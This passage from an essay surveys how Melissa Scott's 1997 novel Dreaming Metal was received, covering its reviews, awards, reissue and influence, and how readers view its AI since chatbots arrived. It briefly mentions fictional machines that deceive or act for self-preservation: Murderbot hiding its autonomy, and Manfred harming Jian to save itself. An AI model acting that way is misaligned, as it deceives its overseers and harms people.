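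The Minneapolis Star Tribune made the novel an "Editor Pick for 1997", according to the publisher's copy at the bookseller Powell's, and praised Scott for making artificial intelligence, "the Frankenstein thing", seem "once again new and stirring". (StoryBundle places the newspaper in Indianapolis, apparently by mistake.) Both this review and the Kirkus review could be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The idea of a machine becoming conscious was very old by 1997, and Scott doesn't seem to have added a new theory of how it might happen, but she set the story among musicians and stage magicians. One Goodreads reader wrote in 2014 that they had never expected a book to combine the lives of such performers with the development of AI.

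The strongest recommendation came in VOYA, a magazine for librarians, in a review by Marsha Valance that Books.org reprints. She gave the novel the magazine's top mark for quality, which means that it is hard to imagine the book being better written. She gave it three out of five for popularity, which means "Will appeal with pushing".

According to a listing at Author Wars, Russell Blackford reviewed the novel for the New York Review of Science Fiction in August 1998, a year after it came out. Blackford is an Australian philosopher and critic who later co-edited a collection on machine minds. The booksellers StoryBundle and Powell's do not quote him.

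### Slow or fast

Readers have disagreed about the pace. Valance called the novel thrilling and fast-paced, and Liz Bourke wrote in Reactor that it "isn't at all slow to get started". The novelist K.V. Johansen, writing on Goodreads in 2017, thought it started more slowly than *Dreamships*. Another Goodreads reader saw it as two books, a slow political drama followed by a quicker and more interesting story about art.

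The scene in the theatre lobby suggests why readers disagree about the book's pace. Micki Tantai's shooting is a dramatic opening, but it happens elsewhere, and the characters stand around trying to get news of it. A reader who cares most about the shooting will think the book moves quickly, while one who notices that everybody is talking may not.

Readers also disagree about the vocabulary. In March 2026 the writer David Nadas complained on Goodreads of a "Jargon Trap", in which technical terms and slang replace description until reading feels like decoding. He also found the pacing as drowsy as that of William Gibson's 1984 cyberpunk novel *Neuromancer*. Others enjoyed the unfamiliar vocabulary, including a reader in 2020 who liked being dropped into the world without preparation. Nadas has a point about the hardware. In the StoryBundle excerpt, Fortune mentions her "IPUs" and never says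 what they are. But she spends a whole paragraph explaining why it matters if the gunman wore a sarang, so Scott does explain the politics, at least there.

### Prizes it won and didn't win

The novel tied with Charles Sheffield's *Tomorrow and Tomorrow* for 23rd place among science fiction novels in the 1998 *Locus* readers' poll, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1998*. Dan Simmons won with *The Rise of Endymion*. This was a normal result for Scott. Her *Night Sky Mine* had come 22nd the year before, and the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Melissa Scott Titles* shows that none of her books placed higher than 20th in that category.

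The novelist Jo Walton reviewed old Hugo Award shortlists in Reactor's *Hugo Nominees* (2011), and listed *Dreaming Metal* among several 1997 novels she would rather have seen nominated than the books that were. She used the phrase "real injustice" only for the omission of Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, which is also about consciousness and life inside computers.

*Dreaming Metal* did not win a Lambda Literary Award, a prize for LGBTQ books, though a Goodreads reader in October 2011 believed it had. Lambda Literary (1998) lists *Bending the Landscape*, an anthology edited by Nicola Griffith and Stephen Pagel, as that year's winner in science fiction and fantasy, and Scott's novel is not among the four other finalists. The mistake is easy to make because two of her earlier novels, *Trouble and Her Friends* and *Shadow Man*, had won the award, and Publishers Weekly mentioned both at the end of its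 review of *Dreaming Metal*.

Because of that belief, the reader expected the prominent same-sex relationships of a Lambda winner and was surprised to find only brief mentions and minor characters. Bourke noticed the same thing and was delighted. In the two Persephone novels, she wrote, every named character shown to be attracted to anyone is queer, and nobody treats this as unusual. She felt "cheated" that she hadn't had these books in her late teens.

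### The second life of the book

The Science Fiction Book Club issued a hardcover in 1997, and Tor published a trade paperback in September 1998. The ebook came out in 2016. Scott's page for the novel gives the date as 16 April, and the library service Hoopla also lists a 2016 edition. *The hard problem of AI and other stories* mentioned in September 2016 that Amazon had many of Scott's older novels for the Kindle.

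The novel still gains a few new readers. More than half of its Goodreads reviews were written after the ebook came out, although only one or two appear each year. About three quarters of the roughly 300 people who have rated it gave it four or five stars. These ratings are probably a little high, since many people who disliked *Dreamships* would not have read the sequel.

Bourke recommended the book in about 2018, judging by the biographical note under her column. She had enjoyed *Dreamships* a lot and enjoyed *Dreaming Metal* even more. The column ran on the site then called Tor.com, which had the same parent company as the novel's original publisher. But she had been working through Scott's books for several columns, and her enthusiasm seems to be her own.

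Athena Andreadis later chose the novel for StoryBundle. The undated page mentions two novels that Scott published in 2023, and a Goodreads reader who got the book from a StoryBundle collection reviewed it in December 2024. In her curator's note, Andreadis calls Scott a "forerunner of several major science fiction tropes", without saying which tropes or who followed her. Andreadis also runs Candlemark & Gleam, the small press that publishes Scott's recent novels, so she had an interest in finding Scott more readers.

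### Looking for its influence

There is very little evidence that *Dreaming Metal* has influenced later fiction, scholarship or debate about AI.

If *Dreaming Metal* influenced later fiction, the best candidates are probably two popular series about machines with minds. The narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) is what remains of a starship's AI, which once had many human bodies and used them to sing. Martha Wells's Murderbot, who first appeared in 2017, is a security unit that legally belongs to a company, hides that it controls itself, and would rather watch serials than work. Readers who know Celeste will recognise much of her in both. In an essay for Glasgow 2024, the team bidding to host that year's World Science Fiction Convention, Robin Reid wrote that both series resonate with Scott's fiction, but that she did not know whether Leckie or Wells had read it. Writers can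 easily come up with a musical or secretive machine independently.

Reid also observed that scholars have paid Scott relatively little attention, and said that for years she could not order the books for her classes. *Dreaming Metal* in particular gets missed. In *Mirrorshade Women*, a doctoral thesis on women's cyberpunk, Lavigne (2008) names Scott as one of the important authors of the 1990s and has a chapter on cyborgs and artificial intelligence, but the only Scott novel in her bibliography is *Trouble and Her Friends*. This is probably because she was looking for near-future stories, and Persephone is a distant planet that people reach by starship. The omission is a pity, because her chapter is about how writers give machines a gender. She criticises earlier novelists for calling an AI "he" without asking why, and could also have asked why a machine on Persephone should have a woman's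 name.

Reference works also pass over the book. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Scott praises *Dreamships* for its treatment of a mind enslaved to run a ship, then describes the sequels in terms of a planet devoted to an online role-playing game. That planet is the setting of *Burning Bright* (1993), which the encyclopedia counts as part of the same series. Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* retrospective on *Dreamships* treats *Dreaming Metal* as the only sequel and gives it about a sentence. It also credits Scott with a 2022 ghost story that, according to the encyclopedia, is by a British writer of the same name.

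The novels have drawn little discussion in nearly thirty years of debate about AI, with only a blog post and a comment on the Black Gate article to report. The commenter found *Dreamships* more plausible than the "Paperclip Maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that destroys the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. Manfred, who hurts Jian while trying to save itself, at least has a motive that people recognise. The blog post's title, *The hard problem of AI and other stories*, plays on the "hard problem of consciousness", the philosophical question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. The blogger's own question is when a program counts as people. A legislature might have to answer that before philosophers solve the hard problem, and Dreampeace wanted roughly this on Persephone.

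### After the chatbots

For a long time, readers who called the novel topical mostly meant its politics. One wrote on Goodreads in July 2016 that Scott would be "racking up the awards" if she had written it the year before. That December, another was grateful for a story in which nationalist terrorism makes every artistic decision political and the people caught up in it just wish it would stop. In 2022, a third couldn't decide whether Scott had been prescient or the world had failed to change. When readers mentioned the AI, they tended to treat it as a concern for the future. A reviewer in 2019 supposed that people would have to deal with AI rights eventually.

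By December 2025 Celeste had started to look dated. The reader who cried over the novel that month also found it odd to meet an "old fashioned version of AI", from a time when people thought a computer might become sentient. Having seen the limitations of real AI and the problems it causes, this reader felt that the novel described "a fantasy we'll never be able to achieve", and would have preferred that fantasy to the AI we have.

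The programs of one year are weak evidence for "never," and a program's limitations are a poor guide to whether it has experiences. The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because the novel contains both kinds of machine. Hardly anyone on Persephone believes that ordinary constructs have minds, however fluently they talk, and most people thought much the same of chatbots in 2025. Celeste startles Fortune as much as it would startle this reader.

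Scott's forecast was less accurate about who would object to AI. On Persephone the hostility comes from labourers, while the musicians of Fire/Work welcome Celeste into their band. None of them seems to lose a job to Celeste, which nobody could mass-produce. When generative AI arrived in the 2020s, musicians, actors and illustrators were among the first to protest, partly because companies had trained the programs on their work.

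Listeners now would also have less reason to take good music from a machine as a sign that it enjoys music. The streaming service Deezer had the pollster Ipsos test 9,000 people in eight countries, and announced in November 2025 that 97 per cent could not tell fully AI-generated music from music made by people. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and has a commercial reason to publicise the result, but it fits everyday experience of song generators. Few people who hear a generated song conclude that the program enjoys music. That inference was already weak in 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. Celeste's playing is a different kind of evidence because, as far as the reviews show, nobody told it to take up music. A song generator that looked for a band without being set up to do so would be far more puzzling than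 one that fooled every listener.
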